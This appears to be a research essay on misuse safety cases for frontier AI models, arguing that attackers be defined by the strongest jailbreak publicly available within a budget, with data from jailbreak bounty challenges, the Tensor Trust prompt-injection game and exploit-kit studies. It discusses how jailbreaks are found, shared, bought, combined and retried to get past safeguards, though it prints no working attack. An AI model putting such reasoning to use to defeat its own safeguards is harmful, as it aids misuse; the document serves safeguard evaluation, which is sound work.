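# Defining misuse attackers by the best publicly available attack

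## Why must a misuse safety case say which attackers it covers?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power, railways and aircraft, and in recent years researchers have begun to adapt the format to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A misuse safety case addresses the danger that someone will deliberately use a model to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a weapon. The developer has to show that the safeguards around the model will hold. Safeguards stop some attackers but not others, so the developer also has to state the case's adversary class, which is the set of attackers it claims the safeguards withstand.

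### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The writer starts with a claim too broad to prove directly, such as that an AI system cannot help cyberattackers, and works down to narrower claims by decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so that "no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes a list of attack scenarios, each of which needs its own argument. Substitution replaces a claim about the world with one about something measurable, so that "the system is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the system failed a set of test tasks that involve finding them". The writer must also defend the assumption behind each step, such as that the list is complete or that the test resembles real life. The work stops when every claim at the bottom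 is narrow enough for a test result, a document or an expert's judgement to support it. The template also records "defeaters", which are ways the evidence might fail to support a claim.

Their template covers an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model could not do the harmful thing even with no protections at all. The developer can no longer argue this once the model is capable enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the case Google DeepMind would make instead. The developer concedes that the model has dangerous capabilities, has a red team try to break the protections, and argues from the results that the protections suffice.

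For an inability case, Goemans and colleagues build each scenario from a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. The developer then asks how much access to the model would increase that actor's chance of causing harm, an increase called uplift. When the case relies on protections, the developer must also ask whether the same actor could get past them. An attacker may have subject expertise or skill at getting past protections without having both. A trained biologist, for example, may not know how to get past a model's protections.

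Full misuse safety cases are still uncommon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports only that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring this style of documentation for their safeguards.

### Why the methods for accidents do not carry over

Shah and colleagues separate misuse from mistakes, in which a system causes harm without knowing that it will. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid unintentionally burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk where there is no adversary, but they do not claim this for misuse.

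Suppose a model's protections fail on one request in 100,000. If users only meet the flaw by chance, a million requests will produce about ten failures, and the developer can ask whether ten is tolerable. But a user who is looking for the flaw only has to find it once. After that, the protections may fail on nearly every request he makes, so the rate of one in 100,000 no longer applies to him. If he shares what he found, others can start from there. A test against attackers therefore shows only what those particular people managed in the time they had, while a test of accidental failures estimates a rate that carries over to ordinary use, as long as the test resembled it.

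Unlike storms, attackers also react to the safeguards they meet. They can rephrase a request, try again a month later, or switch to a competitor's model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which contains a minimum standard for safeguards from the research group FAR.AI, reports that protections vary greatly between companies and between areas of risk, so an attacker whom one model stops could look for another with weaker protections.

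A developer that tests its safeguards by attacking its own system must decide which attackers its red team stands in for. Shah and colleagues describe the simplest argument for such a test, which is that if the developer cannot cause harm with the model in a safe test, an outsider cannot cause real harm either. They call this argument naive because an outsider may put in far more effort, and they propose to compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections or a deliberately weakened version of them. This is sensible, but the size of the advantage needed depends on the attacker. The red team hardly needs one to match an idle teenager, but to match a criminal group with months to work, it may need more than the developer can arrange. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this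 to overall risk needs more research.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models), defines misuse safeguards as technical measures developers use to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. Developers usually use several together.

Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework assistant that has access to this term's examination paper. The school trains the assistant to decline questions about the paper. It also adds two classifiers, which are smaller automated systems. One reads each question before the assistant does, and the other reads each answer before the pupil sees it. Pupils log in under their own names, and an account that sets off the classifiers too often loses access for a week. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*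 (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses much the same layers, pays anyone who reports a hole in them, and makes repairs daily. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this approach "defense in depth" and says that no single mechanism gives perfect protection, but the combination makes the model very difficult to misuse.

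A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and it counts a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only those requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. In the school example, a pupil who gets the assistant to reveal question four has a narrow jailbreak, and a pupil whose method works for every question on the paper has a universal one.

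Sources define "universal jailbreak" differently. Clymer and colleagues require the technique to work on any question the user enters, automatically or with trivial effort, and to produce the same answer as unrestricted access would. The AI Security Institute defines a universal jailbreak as one that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. A technique that works on most dangerous questions but yields somewhat worse answers could meet the institute's definition without meeting the one from Clymer and colleagues. Two developers who both report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak may therefore mean different things.

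Suppose the pupil with the universal method now posts it in the class group chat. The assistant was secure against an ordinary pupil before the post but no longer is, even though the school has changed nothing and no pupil has become cleverer.

### "Robust" is an unfinished sentence

Developers and their critics often argue over whether a model's safeguards are robust, but the word has no definite meaning until someone specifies the attacker. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and found that an expert needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one as in the other. People can cite the second finding to call the better-protected model robust, or the first to deny it. The findings are consistent because the model's safeguards fail against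 an expert with enough time but may well stop an equally skilled person who gives up after an afternoon. Neither finding shows whether the safeguards would stop someone who copies the expert's jailbreak.

*AI Security Leaderboard* refers to a wide range of attackers, including lone actors who used models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups, and states that used models in cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a checklist of ways an argument about cyber misuse can go wrong. It covers changes in what threat actors can do, and scenarios with insiders, organised cybercriminals, and unskilled but persistent attackers. It also warns against equivocation, or using a key term in more than one sense. This can easily happen with "robust". A developer might call a model robust based on evidence about amateurs, and a minister who reads the summary might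 think the claim covers criminal gangs.

Anthropic does not try to avoid the problem by claiming robustness against every attacker. In its June 2026 post announcing the return of Claude Fable 5 after a suspension, the company wrote that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, even though nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It expected many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and it aimed, with its safety partners, to find the major ones before malicious users do.

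Failed attacks also can't prove that no attacker can succeed, since further searching might find an attack that works. And a claim that covers every attacker is false as soon as anyone succeeds, including a researcher who reports the vulnerability only to the developer. Such a claim would constantly be proved false, often for reasons that have little to do with danger.

A developer can claim at the top level of a safety case that the overall risk is low without mentioning attackers. Clymer and colleagues do roughly this in their main claim, which is that expected harm stays below a threshold. But to support that claim, they argue that the model can push risk over the threshold only by helping novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer must therefore explain why helping anyone else would not push risk over the threshold.

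Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic released only to selected partners. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A safety case for such a model that covered only novices would leave out the attackers its developer judged it could help. The case could be sound for novices, but it would not show that the model is safe to release.

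Naming an adversary class also lets the developer cheat, or deceive itself, because any safeguard will pass if the chosen attacker is weak enough. So an outsider must be able to check the description of the attacker, and ideally the developer should write it down before seeing the test results.

### Where the attacker belongs in an evaluation

The fullest official guidance on this comes from the UK. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* form a step-by-step plan, with a template of questions for developers to answer. The steps, as the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises them, are these:

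1. **State the safeguard requirements.** The developer turns a usage rule, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a claim about what the safeguards must prevent.
2. **Establish a safeguards plan.** The developer lists its system safeguards (which stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model), its access safeguards (which keep threat actors out altogether) and its maintenance safeguards (which keep the others working over time). Theft of the model falls outside the plan.
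3. **Document evidence of sufficiency.** This can include red-team results, tests on existing sets of requests and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Safeguards that suffice at release may stop sufficing, for example because new jailbreaks appear.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan suffice.** The developer combines everything into a justification, which the institute would like outside parties to review and, perhaps in redacted form, the public to read.

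A misuse safety case should describe the attacker in its statement of requirements. The institute says only that it is "valuable" for the claims to include the threat actors and any assumptions. Clymer and colleagues, who follow the same five steps, go further and describe the threat actor in detail at this step.

Requiring a safety case to say which attackers it covers seems right, because the later steps depend on it. A red team needs to know how many weeks it has, how much money it may spend, and whether it may buy a jailbreak from a stranger, and the only sensible way to set these limits is by what the covered attackers could do. Reassessment also depends on which attackers are covered. If a new jailbreak goes on sale for $5,000, it defeats a safety case that covers people who would pay that much, but perhaps not one that covers only people who wouldn't. For the final decision, suppose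 a red team finds that an expert needed ten hours to get through. Nobody can call that a pass or a fail until someone has said who would spend ten hours, and who could get the same result without spending them.

The institute leaves open how to describe the attacker, and there are three main options. Under the best-available-attack definition, the developer describes attackers by the strongest attack they can find published or buy within a stated budget, whatever their own skill. The developer can also describe them by effort, meaning how long they would keep trying to get past the safeguards, which is the main quantity in the example by Clymer and colleagues. The third option is to describe them by their skill and resources, as Anthropic does with its "well-resourced threat actors" and Goemans and colleagues do with their technical non-experts.

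## What does it mean to define an attacker by the best attack they can obtain?

Under the best-available-attack definition, the message in the school's group chat changed the adversary class, because every pupil could now obtain the universal method.

The definition needs a system s, a date t and a budget b. Let A(s,t,b) be the set of attacks on s that, at date t, someone has published or is offering for sale for at most b. The adversary class consists of everyone able to use at least one attack in A(s,t,b), and the safety claim must hold for the strongest attack in the set. If r(a) is the share of harmful requests that attack a fulfils, and "strongest" simply means the highest share, then the claim depends on

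R(s,t,b) = max r(a), over all attacks a in A(s,t,b).

A larger budget can add attacks to the set but cannot remove any, so R never falls as b rises. The system's public attack frontier consists of the strongest attacks that anyone can find published or on sale at a given date. R measures how close an attacker with budget b can get to that frontier.

The budget b limits what an attacker spends on the attack, regardless of how much money he has. A millionaire can copy a free attack, so he belongs to the class even when b is zero, but a claim made for b = 0 covers only what he could do with free attacks. The set excludes any attack that its finder keeps secret, whatever the budget.

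The set is never empty, because anyone can ask the model directly for what he wants. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, distinguishes safety evaluations, which measure how a system responds to unmodified harmful requests, from jailbreak evaluations, which measure whether its behaviour gets worse once someone has transformed those requests with an adversarial technique. In the definition of an attacker, an unmodified request counts as an attack with a price of zero. If a model answers 3% of unmodified harmful requests, R is at least 3% at every budget.

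A person belongs to the class if they can use at least one attack in the set, but the claim has to hold for the strongest one. Someone who can use only a weak attack is therefore treated as if they could use the strongest. This exaggerates the danger. A safety case should err in that direction, but doing so may also make a developer give up a true claim. If the strongest attack is very hard to use, the developer can make two claims, one for the people who can use it and one for everyone else.

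Clymer and colleagues come close to this definition but don't adopt it. They define their novice by experience and money, but their hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever they cost less than a novice might conceivably spend. That rule makes sense only if a novice who bought the jailbreak could do as much damage as it allows.

### Discovery, acquisition and execution

The cost of an attack has three parts. Discovery cost is the time, skill and money needed to find a working attack for the first time. Acquisition cost is the time and money needed to get an attack that someone else has found. Execution cost is the time and skill needed to use an attack once it is in hand. So:

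- cost to the finder = discovery + execution
- cost to anyone else = acquisition + execution

Until someone publishes or sells an attack, everyone who wants it has to find it themselves, and people differ enormously in how well they can do that. The pupil who beat the homework assistant may have spent a weekend finding his method, while most of his classmates would have got nowhere in a year. Once he messages it to them, they can read it in a minute. Skill makes little difference to how long it takes to read a message or pay a seller, so a clever pupil's only remaining advantage is in carrying out the attack. That advantage is close to nothing if the method only requires copying out a paragraph.

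Bruce Schneier (2016) makes the same point about hotel doors in *Class Breaks*. Picking each mechanical lock takes skill and time. With an electronic lock, one person may find a design flaw that lets him make a card for every door, and if he publishes his software, anyone can open them all. In the terms used here, a mechanical lock has a high execution cost for every burglar at every door, so a published guide to lockpicking helps only somewhat. The flawed electronic lock has a high discovery cost but almost no execution cost, so publishing the software removes nearly all of the lock's protection.

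Smartcard evaluators already score the difficulty of creating an attack separately from the difficulty of repeating it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft document for the European Union's cybersecurity certification scheme, splits an attack into identification and exploitation. Identification means creating the attack and demonstrating it on the card, while exploitation means repeating it on another card of the same type. ENISA assumes a different attacker carries out the exploitation by following a step-by-step script from the first phase. Evaluators give each phase points for time, expertise, equipment and a few other factors, and more points mean a harder attack.

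Suppose an expert needs more than a month to create an attack, using public information, a few cards and standard equipment. Under ENISA's tables, this scores 11 points: 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. Someone with no particular expertise then follows the expert's script in under a day with the same equipment, which scores 5 points: 3 for time, 0 for expertise and 2 for equipment. ENISA adds the two scores, for a total of 16, because the two phases together make up the complete attack. Once the script was public or on sale, the best-available-attack definition would count only the 5 points for following it, plus whatever it cost to get the script.

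ENISA's sum measures the effort of carrying out the whole attack from scratch, but a misuse safety case also has to cover people who start where someone else finished. ENISA partly accounts for such people when an evaluator invents a new type of attack that also works on other products. After a date set by the certification body, evaluators stop counting the time and expertise that went into developing it. The tables also give more weight to time in exploitation, where a task that takes less than a day scores 3 points, compared with 1 in identification. This fits the idea that work every attacker must repeat protects a card better than work one person does once.

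Two of ENISA's qualifications carry over to AI models. In a footnote, ENISA calls full sharing between the first attacker and later ones a worst-case assumption, since rival criminal organisations may not share an attack that earns them money. The definition accounts for this by including an attack only when someone has published it or put it on sale. ENISA also allows evaluators to require an expert rating for a well-described, freely available procedure if it is very complex to carry out. Once an attack is published, others don't have to discover it themselves, but it can still be very hard to carry out, so the class includes only people who can use an attack, not everyone who can read about it.

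### An example with three attacks

In this invented example, three attacks exist for a model on a given day. Attack 1 is free and gets the model to fulfil 20% of harmful requests, attack 2 costs $500 and achieves 60%, and attack 3 costs $20,000 and achieves 95%. All three are easy to use once obtained.

| Budget | Attacks within budget | Share fulfilled by the strongest | Share after someone publishes attack 3 |
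|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 20% | 95% |
| $1,000 | 1 and 2 | 60% | 95% |
| $30,000 | 1, 2 and 3 | 95% | 95% |

Suppose the developer has determined that risk is acceptable as long as no covered attacker can get more than 70% of harmful requests fulfilled. At first the claim holds for budgets of $0 and $1,000 but fails for $30,000. Then someone who bought attack 3 posts it on the open web. Because the attack is now free, it enters the set at every budget. The three classes merge into one that can get 95% of requests fulfilled, so the claim fails even for a budget of $0.

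R rises in steps. It is the same for every budget from $500 to $19,999, so in this example arguing about whether attackers have $1,000 or $10,000 to spend would be pointless. But raising the budget from $19,000 to $20,000 makes the claim false. A developer that chose $19,000 would be making a true claim while hiding the most important fact about it, so it ought to also publish the price of the next attack above its budget.

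Buyers can also pool their money. Twenty people with $1,000 each can buy attack 3 together, and each gets a full copy because an attack is information. The budget in the claim must therefore be the most that any group of cooperating buyers would spend. The developer can also buy attacks, and in Clymer and colleagues' example it would buy attack 3, because the $20,000 price is within the novice's $30,000 limit, and repair the weakness the attack exploits. If the repair works, attack 3 leaves the set and the class at $30,000 drops back to 60%.

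### What the writer of the claim must fix

It can be hard to decide whether an attack counts as "published or on sale". ENISA treats information as public if anyone can easily obtain it, for instance from the internet, or if the developer gives it to any customer without further conditions. An invitation-only forum doesn't meet that definition, even if it has thousands of members. It seems better to count the effort of getting an invitation as part of the attacker's budget. If a stranger can earn an invitation with a week of friendly posts, the forum's attacks take a week to obtain, so the budget should specify both time and money. If only people with the right connections can get in, no budget is enough, and the forum's attacks should count as private.

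A seller may keep the technique secret and sell only answers. The claim should still count such a paid service as an attack on sale, because the buyer gets the same harmful help without having to carry out the attack. The relevant price is the total for everything the harm requires. If a service charges $5 per answer, someone who needs 300 answers would pay $1,500, which is more than a budget of $1,000 allows.

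It is also unclear whether the set should include unpublished attacks that people could easily assemble from public parts. Developers patch the exact attacks that circulate widely, so copies of them soon look weaker than the versions a moderately persistent person could make. For this reason, *AI Security Leaderboard* treats public sources as a supply of mechanisms to adapt, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks treats a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public" the same as a public one. A developer could make a claim about exact copies true by blocking those copies, and an attacker could get around the block with a small change. But a claim about everything that anyone could ever build from public parts would cover most of the attacks that experts will invent next year.

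The writer needs a cap somewhere between these, such as variants that a person without special skill can produce in a day using free tools. The definition then includes a small, stated amount of discovery effort. The cap could follow ENISA's levels of expertise, allowing changes that a "proficient" attacker can make and excluding those that take an "expert". A proficient attacker can follow an available procedure, adjust the settings that a manual describes, and use a simple procedure that differs only insignificantly from an available one. Redesigning a technique for a new target takes an expert. A writer who prefers a cap in dollars must also say which tools the attacker already has, because the same search may cost much more without a good toolkit.

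The strength of an attack also depends on the harm domain. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* distinguishes a hazard, a potential source or category of harm, from an attack, the mechanism someone uses to bring it about. One attack may get a model to fulfil 95% of requests about one hazard and 5% of requests about another, and the average of 50% describes neither. In the tests for *AI Security Leaderboard*, expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, while the counts in the other four domains held roughly steady or rose. A claim about biology would therefore have become easier to defend between the two versions, unlike a claim about chemistry. The writer should make a separate claim for each domain, with its own set of requests.

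The three-attack example ranks attacks by one percentage, but which attack is strongest also depends on what the user needs and how often he can try. Suppose one attack works on 90% of topics but only half the time, and another works every time but on only 30% of topics. With one try per request, the broad attack fulfils 45% of requests and the reliable one 30%. If the user can keep trying, the broad attack will get close to 90%, while the reliable one stays at 30%. But if every failure risks his account, and the reliable attack covers all the topics he needs, he would do better with that one. Answer quality matters too. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards, so an attack that gets many mediocre answers may score the same as one that gets a few excellent ones.

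Which attack is worse also depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose a plan needs ten separate answers, and the attack's success on each one is independent of the others. Attack 2, at 60% per answer, has about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting all ten. Attack 3, at 95%, has about a 60% chance (0.95^10), which is a hundred times higher. Now suppose that any one of the ten answers would be enough. Even attack 1, at 20%, then has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of success, so the free attack is almost as dangerous as the one that costs $20,000. These figures only illustrate how much the ranking can shift, because real requests are not independent. A safeguard that blocks one question about a topic will often block the next.

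Attackers can also combine attacks. If attack 1 works only on requests that attack 2 already handles, the two together still work on 60% of requests. If attack 1 works only on requests that attack 2 fails on, the two together work on 80%, which would break the developer's limit of 70% at a budget of $1,000. The set should therefore include combinations whose total price fits the budget. No single number captures breadth, reliability and quality, so the safest rule is to require the claim to hold for every attack in the set that no other attack matches or beats on all three. This is more work for the developer, but it prevents the developer from choosing whichever measure makes its safeguards look best.

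Finally, the claim needs a date. If t is the day the tests ended, the claim is already about the past when the model comes out. If t is the day of release, the developer must check for new attacks up to that day, and the claim still doesn't cover the week after. Clymer and colleagues go further and require their evaluations to put an upper limit on the risk forecast for a month ahead, which amounts to a claim about every date in that month. Cryptographers face a similar choice when they rate a cipher by the best known attack on it. With AI models, daily repairs like those in Clymer and colleagues' example also change the system. A repair can remove an attack from the set a day after a new post adds it, so the developer must also state which version of the system the claim covers.

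### What the definition leaves out about the person

This definition describes an attack rather than an attacker. Two people who have read the same post belong to the same class, even if one is a bored student and the other wants to poison a city. The definition replaces only one part of the usual description of an attacker, their skill at getting past safeguards, so the safety case still has to specify their intent, number of attempts and subject expertise.

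Intent matters because publishing an attack increases the number of people who can obtain it far more than the number who want to do harm. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who are not misusers may find and share jailbreaks that misusers then pick up. To judge the danger, a developer therefore has to estimate how many people would both want to cause the harm and try, rather than how many can obtain the attack or how many of its finders are malicious.

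Past experience may be a poor guide to that number. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on how computers let people do things they haven't learned to do, attributes the rarity of murderous doctors and terrorist engineers to their long training, which also instils a moral code. It argues that people who get the ability without the training are often outsiders who aren't bound by professional norms. The essay offers no data for this, and another possible explanation is that years of study put off impulsive people before they qualify. Under either explanation, a developer that estimated intent from the record of trained experts would probably guess too low for a class that anyone can join by reading a post.

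"Number of attempts" can refer to how many projects people start or how much effort they put into them, and a safety case needs both. Clymer and colleagues use "attempt" for a whole project, in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how many such projects occur in a year and, separately, how much time people spend on them. In their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, Clymer and colleagues assume that its release does not change how often people start projects. This assumption simplifies the calculation, but it is doubtful when the attack is free and widely known, because some people may start only once they hear that it works.

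The other meaning is the number of tries at a single request. If attack 2 fails 40% of the time purely by chance, a user who tries each request three times will succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%, which is almost what attack 3 achieves in one try at forty times the price. If attack 2 fails on the same 40% of requests every time, retrying does not help. A test that allows one try per request would not distinguish these two cases. Account bans also limit how many times a user can fail.

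A person's subject expertise determines what they can do with the answers. Anthropic's scale separates skill with language models from expertise in the subject, and a jailbreak gets a lower rating if only some of its outputs work and only an expert can pick them out. A novice can tell when a model refuses but may not notice when its answer is wrong. The same attack may therefore save a trained chemist weeks and mislead an amateur. The set A is the same for both, but the uplift differs, and the safety case should include a separate estimate for each.

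These items are worth specifying separately because a stranger's post can enable thousands of people to get past a safeguard within a day, but it can't teach them chemistry in that time. When a new attack appears, a developer that has separated them can change R at once, then ask whether the estimates of intent, attempts and expertise also need to change. A developer that has written only "low-skilled attackers" has to work out which of these it meant.

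Before attack 3 is published, a complete claim about the three invented attacks might read as follows. As of 1 March, no single publicly available attack gets the current version of the model to fulfil more than 70% of a fixed set of chemistry requests within three tries each. An attack counts as publicly available if it is on the open web, in a forum that a stranger can join within a week, or on sale for $1,000 or less. Variants that a layperson could make in a day also count. The claim covers people without chemistry training, and the developer expects no more than a stated number of them to try each year. With attack 2 on sale for $500, the claim is true if the attack fails on the same requests every time, and false if its failures are random, because retries would then bring it above 70%.

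## How far do shared attacks and tools replace skill?

Defining attackers by the best publicly available attack ignores their own skill at getting past safeguards. This makes sense only if people who copy or buy an attack do about as well with it as the person who found it. "Skill" can mean the ability to find an attack, the ability to use one, or expertise in the harmful task itself, such as breaking into a company's network.

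### Very few people find universal jailbreaks

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Two tests of early versions, on models that Anthropic has long since replaced, give an idea of how many people can find a universal jailbreak.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers, to attack a protected prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, but none of their 113 reports met the standard. When the researchers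 required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no participant got more than six questions answered, even across all of that participant's reports. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for real use.

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a more practical version for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, gives these results:

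| Result | Participants |
|---|---|
| Tried the challenge | 13,960 |
| Passed at least one level | 339 |
| Passed all eight levels | 4 |
| Passed all eight with a universal jailbreak | 1 (a team of two) |

The 339 participants who passed a level spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, an average of about 11 hours each. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days.

Success was clearly rare, but this doesn't prove that it took rare skill. If everyone had the same small chance of success in each hour of trying, a handful of people would still have succeeded by luck. The definition doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Either way, almost everyone who put in a serious effort ended the week without a universal jailbreak, and the team that had one could have given it to all the others.

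The challenge also made searching for a jailbreak easier than it would normally be. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and gave participants an automated grader that checked whether an answer was detailed enough. People searching on their own have to judge the answers themselves, which is hard without expertise in the subject. They don't need to judge as carefully if they copy a jailbreak that others have already checked. Sharing can therefore replace some of the subject expertise needed to find an attack, but not the expertise needed to carry out the harmful task.

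Later versions have mostly done better. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first retested the older design and found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. Testing a redesigned system turned up only one, after 100 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found none in a version of the redesign that used less compute, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. More than 1,700 hours of red teaming on the final system produced no jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

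The absence of a universal jailbreak in those 1,700 hours is, by itself, weak evidence that finding one has become harder. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at that rate, 1,700 hours would produce none about 63% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues do have other evidence that the final system is stronger, since red-teamers found serious but less than universal weaknesses in it more slowly than in the other systems they tested.

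If the winning team had posted its method during the challenge, the other participants would only have needed to copy it. People who find jailbreaks do sometimes publish them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that developers' reporting programmes usually impose strict confidentiality agreements, and that many finders post on X instead. They are campaigning for better reporting channels and don't say how many finders do this, but one public post is enough if the method works for everyone who reads it.

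### What people do with attacks they have seen

Most shared jailbreaks do not spread widely. *Do Anything Now* (2023) sorted 1,405 jailbreak prompts from online communities into 131 groups of similar prompts. About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups appeared in two places and were shared by two accounts over 42 days, while the larger groups appeared in seven places and were shared by 24 accounts over 208 days. The paper suggests that the larger groups may have spread because they worked better. If so, an outsider could find a good attack by looking for one that many people had shared. But the figures count people who posted prompts, not people who copied them, and they don't show how well the copies worked.

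*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) could follow individual copies because it used the records of Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, and wrote messages meant to make other players' models grant access. After an attack, the account's owner could read the full message and see whether it had worked. The records cover more than 400,000 attacks on other players between June 2023 and February 2024.

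| Where the attacker's message came from | Share of attacks | Share of successful break-ins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker had received the same message earlier | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| The attacker had received a similar message earlier | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| The attacker was the first to use the message | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it, but the attacker had not received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

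Copied messages succeeded four times as often as new ones, partly because players chose what to copy. Within a week, they reused 10% of the messages that had beaten their own defence, but only 0.7% of those that had failed. Because of this selection, the table doesn't show how much better a given player became by copying. But the selection doesn't weaken the case for the definition, because a person choosing among published jailbreaks can also pick one that has already worked.

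Messages similar to someone else's did about half as well as exact copies. Editing may have made them worse, or players may have edited messages mainly when the originals had stopped working. Players who started from someone else's message still did about twice as well as those who started from nothing.

In the game, shared attacks mostly helped people who were already attacking, which gives less support to the idea that a published attack turns bystanders into attackers. Chen and colleagues compared attacks that had beaten a player's defence with attacks that had failed against it. Success raised the chance of reusing the message by 17.4 percentage points among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, but by only 0.4 points among those who had made none.

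This evidence is more limited for true beginners. Of the 3,244 players who attacked anyone, only 77 had received an attack before making their first, and six of those 77 began with a message they had received. Tensor Trust also rewarded attacking, and a player needed no knowledge of chemistry or network security to benefit from a successful attack. The models were older and weaker too, and GPT-3.5 Turbo guarded most of the accounts. The game is good evidence that people can reuse attacks they didn't find, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many new people a public jailbreak would tempt into serious crime.

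Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports, from outside the game, that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can get help with weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian criminals have used jailbreaks in hacking. If the reports about Boko Haram are right, people who did not invent these techniques can learn them. They may also need a teacher, which would mean that using the techniques takes some skill. A safety case would then have to treat an organisation that can train its members differently from a person who has only a forum post.

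### Conventional hackers keep using old attacks

Computer criminals have had much longer to accumulate shared tools. An exploit is a working method for attacking software through a vulnerability, or flaw in its code, and criminals sell exploits in packages called exploit kits. According to *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018), kits in the years before its publication usually contained only three or four exploits each, yet they were used in millions of attacks. Attackers reused the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale.

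Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this through the cost of developing new exploits. Their attacker already has an exploit, which reaches fewer machines as owners repair them. Developing another costs C up front, and each machine it reaches brings in r. Let G be the number of machines that the new exploit would add to those the old one could reach. Let λ be the rate at which owners repair machines and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. When the amount in brackets is at least 1, the attacker does best to wait for a time

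T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − G × δ/(λ + δ)].

The attacker waits longer when the new exploit costs more relative to what he earns from each machine, and less if it would open up many more machines. For a second exploit against the same version of the same program, G is zero, so he has little reason to pay for it while the first still works. Allodi and colleagues call this attacker "work-averse". He may be able to develop a new exploit, but he puts it off as long as the old one earns enough.

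To test the model, they used records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. Because they couldn't observe when attackers decided to develop an exploit, they looked at pairs of attacks on similar computers and checked whether the second attack targeted the same vulnerability as the first. It usually did, in all four categories of software they examined. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

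Attackers used two different exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer. This fits the model despite seeming to be an exception, because the second exploit was almost a copy of the first and took almost no work to develop. It also suggests that attackers will adapt an old attack when doing so takes little work.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation: only a few people have the skill to write exploits, and everyone else has to wait for them. They doubt this because several sellers compete in underground markets, but they can't rule it out because their data doesn't identify the attackers. Under either explanation, most attackers use what someone else has made, whether because they are lazy or because they can't write exploits themselves. The study doesn't prove this, but relies on earlier research on underground markets for the view that mass attackers draw on a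 shared pool of tools.

The model also leaves out highly specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets and build tools to attack them. These groups have the resources to develop an exploit that nobody else has, so a safety case that covers them can't rely on published attacks to show what they can do.

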